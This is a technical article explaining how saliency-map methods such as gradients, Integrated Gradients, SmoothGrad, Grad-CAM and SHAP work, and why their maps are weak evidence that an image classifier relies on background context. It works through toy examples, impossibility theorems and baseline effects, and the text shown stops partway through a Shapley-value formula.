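# Saliency maps as evidence of context reliance in image classifiers, and the checks they need

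## What saliency maps compute and what context reliance means

A saliency map is an array of numbers that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one output of an image classifier. People usually view it as a heatmap over the image. The classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in pixel values and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. Auditors, meaning anyone who checks how a classifier behaves, use saliency maps to argue that it responds to context, such as a background, a hospital tag on an X-ray, or a photographer's watermark, instead of the object. How far a map can support that argument depends on what its numbers mean, which varies considerably with the procedure used to produce it (called a saliency method or attribution method).

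The running example is a bird classifier from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of how classifiers come to depend on the wrong features. The classifier is meant to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds by the characteristics of the bird. Most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them and most landbirds have land, so a network can do well in training by using the background, much as another well-known classifier used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Such a network then struggles with a landbird in front of a lake. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a photograph of a duck on a pond "waterbird", and an auditor wants to know whether the label came from the duck or the pond.

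### The class score and its gradient

The image is $x$, the value of pixel $i$ is $x_i$, and the score of class $c$ is $S_c(x)$. The label is the class with the highest score. Most networks also use the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the user of a saliency method has to choose whether to explain a score or a probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score, because a class's probability can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. But an auditor who maps one class's raw score can miss context that affects the label. With two classes, the label depends on the difference between the waterbird score and the landbird score, so a pond that only lowers the landbird score can determine the label without appearing on a map of the waterbird score.

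The simplest map is the gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry of the gradient gives the rate at which the class score would change if a pixel's value changed very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues motivated using the gradient with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, in which the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. At each pixel, they kept the largest absolute gradient value across the three colour channels. Computing the map needs a single backward pass through the network.

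A gradient on the pond therefore describes the effect of changing the pond slightly, which can be completely different from the effect of removing it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the entire output. Researchers call this saturation. If the water in an image has already pushed the waterbird score to its maximum, the pond may look irrelevant on a gradient map.

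### Four variations on the gradient

No formula for importance is correct by default. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a method has to divide one prediction among many unknowns, one for each input feature, so there are infinitely many solutions unless the method adds constraints. Much of the literature consists of proposals for different constraints.

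*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. The argument for it is that in a linear classifier, the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. Its drawback is that a pixel with value zero always gets zero saliency, which *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with a black ball on a white background. Similarly, if the software encodes black as 0, a black coot on bright water vanishes from the map and the water receives all of the saliency, whatever the classifier relies on.

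*Integrated Gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by collecting gradients along a route. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for the absence of features. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each pixel has travelled:

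$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over discrete steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. The user can check the approximation because the scores should add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In the flat example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the method gives the input a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

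Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided between the duck and the pond, which depends heavily on the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets 1/2, but with $(1, 0)$, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. If $x_1$ is the bird and $x_2$ is the water, then water gets half the credit under the first baseline and all of it under the second, even though the classifier and photograph are the same. Neither answer is an error, because the first compares the photograph with an empty image and the second compares it with a bird on dry land.

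Researchers disagree about which baseline to use for images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image. Sarpong and Commey call a zero baseline almost always wrong for images, since black pixels are also features, and prefer a blurred or average image. Mathematical results about Integrated Gradients do not settle the choice, because the user still has to supply the baseline. The original paper claimed that the method is unique in certain respects, and other researchers published counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four sets of conditions that do single it out within a class of methods.

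*SmoothGrad* averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the photograph:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues observed that derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and reasoned that a local average would be more meaningful than the value at one point. Judging by eye, they settled on noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They also compared methods on "visual coherence", meaning, for example, that highlights fall on the object and not on the background. Anyone auditing for context reliance should be wary of that criterion, because a map that highlights a pond in the background scores worse even when the classifier uses the pond. The name SmoothGrad is used for two different formulas. The original averages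 signed gradients, which gives exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier. Sarpong and Commey take absolute values before averaging, and they note that this variant is not the gradient of any smoothed classifier.

*Guided backpropagation* changes the backward pass itself. Networks are full of ReLU units, and in an ordinary backward pass a signal gets through such a unit only if the unit was active on the image. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added the rule that negative signals must stop as well. If $f^l$ is the unit's activation and $R^{l+1}$ the signal that arrives from above, the signal passed down is

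$$R^l = \mathbf 1[f^l > 0]\;\mathbf 1[R^{l+1} > 0]\; R^{l+1}$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The maps look crisp. They are not true gradients, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, and Wang and colleagues list as a clear drawback that the method cannot identify features that count against a class. It also fails the randomisation tests of Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

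### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM moves the computation from the pixels to a layer deep inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method first weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, then adds the weighted maps and discards whatever is negative:

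$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) wanted maps that differ between classes. Guided backpropagation had given nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph. The researchers used the last convolutional layer, which they considered the best compromise between meaning and location, and reported that maps from shallower layers separate the classes less well.

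The drawback is low resolution. In VGG, a network common at the time, the last convolutional grid has 14 × 14 cells, so for an input of 224 × 224 pixels each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Software then smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. Saliency from a duck will spill over its outline onto the water, and the smaller the duck, the larger the share that spills. Because of the final ReLU, water that counts against "landbird" will not appear on the landbird map.

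### Methods that alter the image

Some methods, such as occlusion, need no gradients. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied it to convolutional networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. A grey square over the duck's head may lower the score a lot, while one over a corner of the pond may not lower it at all.

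LIME divides the image into regions, hides random combinations of them, and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which regions were visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The map shows the model's coefficient for each region.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. The regions of the photograph are added to an empty reference image one by one, in random order, and the pond's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the pond is added, taken over all possible orders. The number of evaluations needed for an exact calculation doubles with each region and exceeds a million for 20 regions, so software estimates the value from a sample. Occlusion measures only the case in which every other region is already present. Sarpong and Commey stress that all these methods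 run the classifier on images unlike those it was trained on, so its response to a grey square is partly a response to how unusual the image is.

Every method in the table below takes the trained classifier, one image and one class as input. The methods differ in what else they need and in what the user must decide.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Choices that change the map |
|---|---|---|
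| Gradient | One backward pass | Score or probability; sign; how to merge colour channels |
| Gradient times input | One backward pass | The same, and the pixel value that encodes black |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at 20 to 300 images | Baseline; number of steps |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients at about 50 noisy copies | Noise level; number of copies; sign before averaging |
| Guided backpropagation | A modified backward pass | Score or probability; how to merge colour channels |
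| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | Layer; how to enlarge the grid |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | Patch size; fill colour |
| LIME | Outputs only | Regions; fill; weighting; number of samples |
| SHAP | Outputs only, in its general form | Regions; reference values; number of samples |

A signed map distinguishes pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it, but the sign of a gradient can simply reflect brightness. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. They found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For display, they also cap the highest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels would otherwise make the rest of the picture look black. This is harmless for viewing but can distort sums computed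 from the capped values.

### Comparing two maps

Much of the evidence about saliency maps consists of comparisons between maps, and a few measures recur. Spearman rank correlation replaces the $n$ scores in each map by their ranks and measures how well the ranks agree. Without ties it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order, through about 0 for unrelated maps, to −1 for the reverse order. Adebayo and colleagues compute it both with and without absolute values, and the two can disagree completely. The three-pixel maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a correlation of −1 as they stand and 1 after taking absolute values.

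The structural similarity index, or SSIM, comes from research on image quality. It compares two pictures window by window. For windows with means $\mu_a, \mu_b$, variances $\sigma_a^2, \sigma_b^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

with small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. So do two blank ones, and for that reason a pair of mostly empty maps can reach a high SSIM without agreeing on anything of interest.

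Top-pixel overlap is the fraction of pixels that the highest-scoring 10% of each map have in common. Unrelated maps will share about 10% of these pixels by chance. Intersection over union (IoU) is a stricter measure that divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. Two sets of equal size that share half their pixels have an IoU of one third, and the chance level for top-10% sets is about 0.05. Researchers also compute IoU between a map's top pixels and an outline that a person has drawn around the object. A high value then means that the map agrees with the person, but it doesn't establish that the map agrees with the classifier, which is called faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey warn that measures of this kind conflate the two.

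### Context, context effect and context share

Context means everything in the image outside the object or finding that defines the label. For the duck, that is the pond, the reeds, the sky and any signature in the corner. Someone has to decide where the boundary lies, and some cases are unclear, such as whether the duck's reflection is part of the duck.

The quantity the auditor cares about is the context effect: the change in the classifier's output when the context changes and the object stays as it was. If $x_{obj}$ denotes the object's pixels, $x_{ctx}$ the original context and $\tilde x_{ctx}$ a replacement, then

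$$E_c(x) = S_c(x_{obj}, x_{ctx}) - S_c(x_{obj}, \tilde x_{ctx})$$

A context effect depends on what replaces the original context, such as a meadow or plain grey, so a report of the effect has to name the replacement. Context reliance is the classifier's dependence on context, shown by nonzero context effects over a set of images. Effects on different photographs can have opposite signs and cancel in an average, so the auditor needs to see their spread.

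A saliency map offers a different quantity, the context share. It is the sum of absolute saliency on the context divided by the sum over the whole image:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i \in ctx} |M_i|}{\sum_i |M_i|}$$

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it also hides whether a pond counts for or against the label.

A raw context share is easy to misread, because backgrounds are large. Say the context fills 70% of a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which is about 35,000 of its 50,000 pixels. A map of random numbers will put about 70% of its saliency there. An auditor who announces that 70% of the saliency falls on the background has then measured the size of the duck. The remedy is to divide by area. If the context fills a fraction $a$ of the pixels, the ratio $s/a$ is 1 for a random map, and

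$$r = \frac{s/a}{(1-s)/(1-a)}$$

compares the average context pixel with the average object pixel.

Correcting for area can reverse a conclusion. In one photograph, a distant duck fills 10% of the frame and the context share is 80%. In a close-up, the duck fills 60% and the context share is 60%. The raw shares suggest more context reliance in the first photograph. After correction, a context pixel there carries on average 0.44 times the saliency of a duck pixel, compared with 2.25 times in the close-up. XRAI, an earlier method, similarly adds up Integrated Gradients over each region of an image and divides by the region's area.

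Dividing by area also has drawbacks. With Integrated Gradients, the signed sum over a region is that region's part of the score difference. The divided value no longer has this meaning, so it makes sense to report $s$ and $a$ side by side. Random scatter is also an easy standard to exceed. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which depends only on the image. Rippled water is full of edges, so a map of that sort would give it more than its area's share of saliency regardless of what the classifier relied on.

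### From a map to a claim of harm

Arguing from a heatmap to a warning about harm takes four steps, each of which needs its own support: from the map to a context share, from the share to a context effect, from the effect to a spurious cue, and from the cue to harm.

Calculating the share from the map is mostly routine, but it requires an accurate outline of the object and a correction for area. It also requires the auditor to have chosen the class, baseline, layer and treatment of signs before looking at the result. The example of the coot on bright water shows why this last condition matters.

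Inferring context reliance from saliency depends mostly on the link between context share and context effect. The inference assumes that saliency on the pond indicates how the score would change if the pond changed, and Sarpong and Commey identify reading attributions as causal effects as a pervasive mistake. A toy classifier shows that the share can be large when the effect is zero. Suppose the waterbird score is $\min(1, b + w)$, where $b$ is the evidence from the bird and $w$ the evidence from the water, and both equal 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each of them 1/2, a context share of 50%. Removing the water leaves the score at 1, so the context effect is zero. (The plain gradient is zero for both, so its context share is undefined.) The classifier still relies on water in other images. When the bird is hidden in reeds and $b$ is 0, the water alone produces a score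 of 1, and removing it lowers the score to 0. The effect on one photograph doesn't establish the effect on others, so the definition of context reliance refers to a set of images.

Even if the auditor establishes a context effect, no measurement on the classifier can show that the water is a spurious cue. A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds on water, from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. Water is harder to judge than the signature because the survey counts it as spurious only on the premise that the task is to classify by the bird's own characteristics. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the background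 would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

Some context is good evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues make this point about an image of a cabbage butterfly, where their method also highlights the leaf. They note that this makes it difficult to score a saliency method by how much of the map falls inside a box around the object. A birdwatcher who sees a distant silhouette on a lake will reasonably think of ducks first. Whether a classifier may also use the water as evidence depends on what its users want from it, so an auditor should ask them before calling that reliance a fault.

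Context reliance causes harm only if three further conditions hold. First, the correlation between background and label has to weaken or break where people use the classifier, as it does for a landbird photographed in front of a lake. Second, the effect has to be large enough to change labels. If the waterbird score leads by 5 points and a change of background moves it by 0.2, the label stays the same. Third, the resulting errors have to matter to someone. A classifier that relies heavily on water could work for years on a camera that films only one pond, but fail on its first day in a city park.

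## What mathematics says a saliency map can and cannot show

The share of saliency on the context does not show how much the context affects the output. In the earlier example of the classifier $\min(1, b + w)$, the water received half the saliency but had no effect. A classifier that needs both features can have an identical map, even though the water does affect its output.

### Two classifiers with the same map

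Let $o$ stand for the object and $c$ for the context, with 1 meaning that a feature is fully present and 0 that it is absent. In the photograph of the duck on the pond both equal 1, and the baseline is 0 for both. For one classifier, either feature suffices for a full score:

$$f_{either}(o, c) = o + c - oc$$

The other classifier needs both:

$$f_{both}(o, c) = oc$$

Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, on which $o$ and $c$ both equal $\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $c$ is $1 - o$ for $f_{either}$ and $o$ for $f_{both}$, so the context receives

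$$\int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

The calculation for the object is the same, so both maps are (1/2, 1/2), with a context share of 50%. But if someone removes the pond and keeps the duck, the score of $f_{either}$ stays at 1, while the score of $f_{both}$ drops from 1 to 0.

| | $f_{either}$ | $f_{both}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients for $(o, c)$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
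| SHAP for $(o, c)$, reference 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Plain gradient for $(o, c)$ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Context share, Integrated Gradients | 50% | 50% |
| Drop in score when the context is removed | 0 | 1 |

A different formula would not help if it kept two properties that researchers usually want, completeness and symmetry. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Symmetry, as Wang and colleagues define it, means that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and their values are equal in both the image and the baseline. Both toy classifiers treat $o$ and $c$ alike, and their outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, so any complete and symmetric method must give $o$ and $c$ scores of 1/2 each in both classifiers.

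The plain gradient, which is not complete, separates $f_{both}$ from $f_{either}$ and gives the right context effects, but only because both formulas are straight lines in $c$ when $o$ is fixed. The slope at the photograph therefore equals the full effect of removing the context. If we replace $f_{both}$ with $\min(1, 2oc)$, which still needs both features but saturates, the gradient at $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0, 0)$, the same as for $f_{either}$, even though removing the pond still lowers the score from 1 to 0.

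The 50% share has some meaning for $f_{either}$ because this function, like $\min(1, b + w)$, relies on context when the bird is hidden. But the share does not determine how much the context affects the output for the photograph from which the auditor computed it.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose an auditor who sees the map (1/2, 1/2) reports a context effect with probability $p$. The report is right with probability $p$ if the classifier is $f_{both}$ and with probability $1 - p$ if it is $f_{either}$. These probabilities add up to 1 for any $p$, and an auditor who tossed a biased coin without looking at the map would do just as well.

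Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a much more general result of this kind. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, among them Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity requires that if a classifier is a sum of simpler functions, its saliency scores are the sums of theirs. The theorem concerns questions about how the output behaves as a feature varies over some range around its value in the image, for example whether the waterbird score would fall if the pond were slightly darker. A test takes the saliency scores and answers yes or no. Its sensitivity is its chance of a correct yes, and its specificity is its chance of a correct no, each in the worst case over the class of models. For any such test,

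$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

"Random guessing" means a test that ignores the model and returns yes with a fixed probability. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not imply that an auditor will be wrong half the time about the classifiers people actually train.

Two conditions apply. The class of models must contain piecewise linear functions, meaning functions made of straight pieces, which is an easy condition for neural networks with ReLU units. And the baseline must lie outside the range that the question is about. Three classifiers that read only the brightness of the pond, $c$, show why these conditions are enough to cause trouble:

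$$\min(1, 2c), \qquad \max(0, 2c - 1), \qquad \min(4c,\ 3 - 2c)$$

All three give 0 at the baseline $c = 0$ and 1 at the photograph $c = 1$. Since there is only one feature, its saliency must be 1 in every case by completeness. If the pond is darkened to $c = 0.9$, the first score stays at 1, the second falls to 0.8 and the third rises to 1.2. Saliency can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the total change from baseline to photograph, and the change between the baseline and the tested range can always make up the difference. Bilodeau and colleagues also treat groups of features, which an auditor needs because a pond consists of thousands of pixels.

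The theorem does not cover what happens when the baseline itself replaces the context. But the answer to that question differs between $f_{either}$ and $f_{both}$, so saliency maps from methods that are also symmetric still cannot answer it.

The theorem does not cover three other cases. In a linear model, the slope near the photograph is the same as the slope everywhere else, so the model's behavior between the baseline and the tested range cannot mislead the auditor. The second case is infinitesimal changes, whose effect is given by the plain gradient. For the three pond classifiers at $c = 1$, the gradient has the correct values of 0, 2 and −2. The theorem also does not limit what an auditor can learn by running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that an auditor can use repeated evaluations on altered inputs to answer a question that cannot be answered from the saliency scores.

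Secondary accounts tend to misstate the theorem. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. But Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity; satisfying them just does not justify the inference. Their summary better describes a different theorem, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which has a computer-checked proof. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders, and then no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. (Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up.) That result limits general statements about classifiers trained on a given set of photographs. An audit of one fixed classifier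 does not need a ranking that also holds for other classifiers trained on the same photographs.

### When a region is used but predicts nothing

Linear models escape the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, yet they are easy to misread for another reason, which Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out for a model with two features. Their example translates readily into birds. Imagine that waterbirds are pale ($z = 1$) and landbirds dark ($z = -1$), and that the light in a photograph, $\eta$, varies from day to day in the same way for both. The measured brightness of the bird is $x_1 = z + \eta$. The brightness of the sky is $x_2 = \eta$. The sky alone is useless for predicting the label. But the classifier

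$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z$$

is always right, because it uses the sky to subtract the light. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable: it has no association with the label, but it improves predictions by removing noise from a feature that has one.

The gradient of this classifier is $(1, -1)$, so half of the absolute saliency falls on the sky. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $x_1$ and $-x_2$; for a pale bird in light $\eta = 1$ the scores are 2 and −1, and the sky's share is a third. SHAP and LIME also give the sky a nonzero score. In the general version of the model, the noise in the two features is only partly correlated, and the best classifier weights the suppressor by

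$$\left|\frac{w_2}{w_1}\right| = \frac{|\rho|\, s_1}{s_2}$$

times as much as the bird, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. If the correlation is 0.8 and the bird's brightness is three times as noisy as the sky's, the sky gets 2.4 times the weight of the bird and 71% of the gradient map. Looking only at the top-ranked feature therefore doesn't solve the problem.

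Such a map correctly describes what the classifier computes. Painting the sky black without changing the bird lowers $x_2$ from 1 to 0 and raises the score from 1 to 2, which is a real context effect. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the sky is a shortcut. If the developers act on that conclusion and force the classifier to ignore the sky, it is left with $z + \eta$ and starts to make errors whenever the light is unusual. Real changes in the light alter the bird and the sky together, so they leave the original classifier's output unchanged. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use such cases to question the notion of a model "using a feature". They suggest that lighting, weather and objects that cover part of the target can be suppressors in photographs.

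Researchers disagree about what importance should mean. Haufe and colleagues hold that, for purposes such as finding faults in models and data, a method should give a feature importance only if the feature has a statistical association with the label. The axiom of sensitivity, which Integrated Gradients satisfies, instead requires a nonzero score for any feature if changing it from its baseline value changes the prediction. No method can meet both requirements for the sky in the bird example. Wilming and colleagues find methods that give suppressors a score of zero, such as Pattern, which scores each feature of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output. For the sky, that covariance is zero because the light is independent of $z$. An auditor who used Pattern to look for context effects would therefore miss the sky's effect on the prediction, even though editing the photo would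 reveal it.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and it seems better to treat these as two questions. Context reliance is about influence. A spurious cue, by definition, also has to predict the label in the training data, which the auditor can check without using the classifier by counting how often the cue occurs with each label.

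Confusing the two questions can also produce the opposite error, in which a map highlights a region that predicts the label but that the classifier never reads. SHAP needs a rule for the output when a region is missing. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a marginal rule, which fills the gap with reference values regardless of the rest of the image, from a conditional rule, which fills it with what the visible regions make likely. The rules agree only when features are independent. Take a classifier $f = o$ that looks only at the bird, and training data in which half the photographs show a waterbird and every waterbird, and nothing else, has water behind it. Under the conditional rule, showing only the water raises the expected score from 1/2 to 1, because water implies a waterbird. Averaging over both orders gives

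$$\phi_c = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14$$

The bird's attribution is also 1/4, so the context share is 50% for a classifier whose context effect is zero on every photograph. Under the marginal rule, the water's attribution is zero. The marginal rule is the right one for auditing context reliance, even though it requires running the classifier on unrealistic images.

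A cue's association with the label doesn't show whether the cue is bad, either. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, divide each image into a signal that predicts the label and a distractor that does not. In their example of cows and camels, sand belongs to the signal because it appears with camels in the data. A method that recovered the signal perfectly would therefore highlight the sand along with the camel.

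### Regions that the network cannot see

The maps discussed so far correctly describe at least some property of the classifier or its data, but class activation maps, which include Grad-CAM, can put saliency on pixels that have no influence on the output. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) traces this to the single weight that these methods give each feature map. The weight applies to the whole feature map, even if later layers discard part of it.

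Grad-CAM can assign saliency to a cell that cannot affect the score. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with activation 1, and the next layer multiplies the top cell by 1 and the bottom cell by 0. The gradients are 1 and 0, which Grad-CAM averages to 1/2. It then multiplies both activations by 1/2, so the two cells get equal saliency. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by the gradient of that same cell, gives 1 and 0.

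Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a real network with this blind spot. In a version of VGG16 whose last convolutional grid has 14 rows, they permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower nine rows to the rest of the network. Each remaining cell draws on a large patch of the image, so only the bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot influence the output. The network was still a competent classifier. After training on ImageNet, its first choice was right for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this change.

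The researchers then made images with two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the blind strip. They measured the saliency in the strip, which should be 0, by its Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) as a percentage of the norm of the whole map.

| Method | Composites of ImageNet photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
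| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These percentages are not context shares. A perfectly even map would score about 49 percent, because the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49, so Grad-CAM puts less saliency on the strip than an even map would. But any saliency there is a false alarm, because the classifier does not rely on the strip. If the strip had contained a pond instead of a second bird, saliency on the water would have looked like evidence of context reliance.

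Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the effect should be expected in a simplified network with random weights. If the network has more than 20 filters and a single layer after the convolution, the average Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image contains something the filters respond to, including the part that cannot affect the network's output. The proof covers only an untrained network, and the evidence that the problem persists after training comes from the VGG experiment.

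The effect of averaging the gradients depends on the architecture. Many networks since VGG, such as ResNets, average each final feature map over all its cells before a linear layer. Every cell within each map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same result up to scale. The auditor should be suspicious of a Grad-CAM map when the layers after the chosen grid treat positions differently, which is always possible with dense layers or when the map comes from an earlier layer.

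### Cues that the baseline hides

A missing highlight can mislead as easily as a false one. Like gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels zero saliency, no matter how steeply the score depends on them, because their distance from the baseline is zero.

Suppose a photographer signs waterbird pictures in black ink and the classifier has learned to look for the signature. Let $c$ be the brightness of the signed corner, with score $f(c) = 1 - c$. The signature is there, so $c = 0$ and the score is 1. A black baseline gives

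$$(0 - 0) \times (-1) = 0$$

and a white one gives

$$(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$$

Painting over the ink in white lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the classifier depends entirely on a cue that the black-baseline map leaves blank. The map still satisfies completeness, because the black baseline image also scores 1 and the attributions correctly sum to zero. An auditor can guard against this problem by checking the baseline image's score before reading the map. If the classifier already labels that image a waterbird, the map cannot account for whatever produces that label.

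Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature salience* how arbitrary the treatment of dark and bright can be. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which carried a translucent watermark that brightened the area beneath it. They then repeated the experiment with the colour encoding reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures were the same, and the networks classified them about equally well. For each map, the researchers divided the average saliency on the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, which is the area-corrected ratio $s/a$ with the watermark as the context.

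With the usual encoding, adding the watermark raised this ratio for all five methods tested. With the inverted encoding, it lowered the ratio for GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, and for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network by fixed rules. It also lowered the ratio for Integrated Gradients in the networks trained on images with watermarks, including those for which the watermark helped predict the label. Deconvolution and another version of LRP still highlighted the watermark. An all-zero baseline is black in one encoding and white in the other, so someone who keeps the software's default baseline and changes only the file format may get the opposite map.

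Other baselines also have blind spots, but in different places. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes several baselines for image classifiers and what each assumes about missing information. A blurred copy of the photograph, for instance, is a sensible way to represent missing detail. But blurring hardly changes calm, evenly coloured water, so the distance between the photograph and the baseline is close to zero there, and the pond nearly disappears from the map. The auditor therefore cannot use this baseline to find out whether the classifier recognises water by its colour.

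Methods that cover or replace regions have the same weakness, since covering a grey cue with a grey square changes nothing. They can also make an unimportant region look important, because the altered image is unusual. Bhalla and colleagues note that masking the sky behind a camel with a uniform colour may change the prediction drastically even if the sky was unimportant. They address this by adapting the classifier so that erasing irrelevant regions has little effect on its predictions. The adapted classifier stays close to the original on their measures, but an auditor who has to answer for the original would be examining a different model.

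### What can still be inferred

These results mean that we can't infer the size of a context effect from a context share, or assume that the classifier doesn't use a blank region. Some weaker inferences still hold. If the gradient at a pixel is nonzero, small enough changes to that pixel alter the score. If Integrated Gradients gives a pixel a nonzero attribution, the gradient at that pixel must be nonzero somewhere on the line from the baseline to the photograph. The output therefore depends on that pixel for some image along the line, though that image may be a half-faded picture that no camera would produce. In a network like the masked VGG, a nonzero value in a class activation map doesn't guarantee that the output depends on the pixel.

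Shapley values allow a slightly stronger conclusion. If the auditor treats the whole object as one region and the whole context as another, and writes 0 for a fixed reference, the exact value for the context is

$$\phi_c = \tfrac12\big[f(0, c) - f(0, 0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(o, c) - f(o, 0)\big]$$

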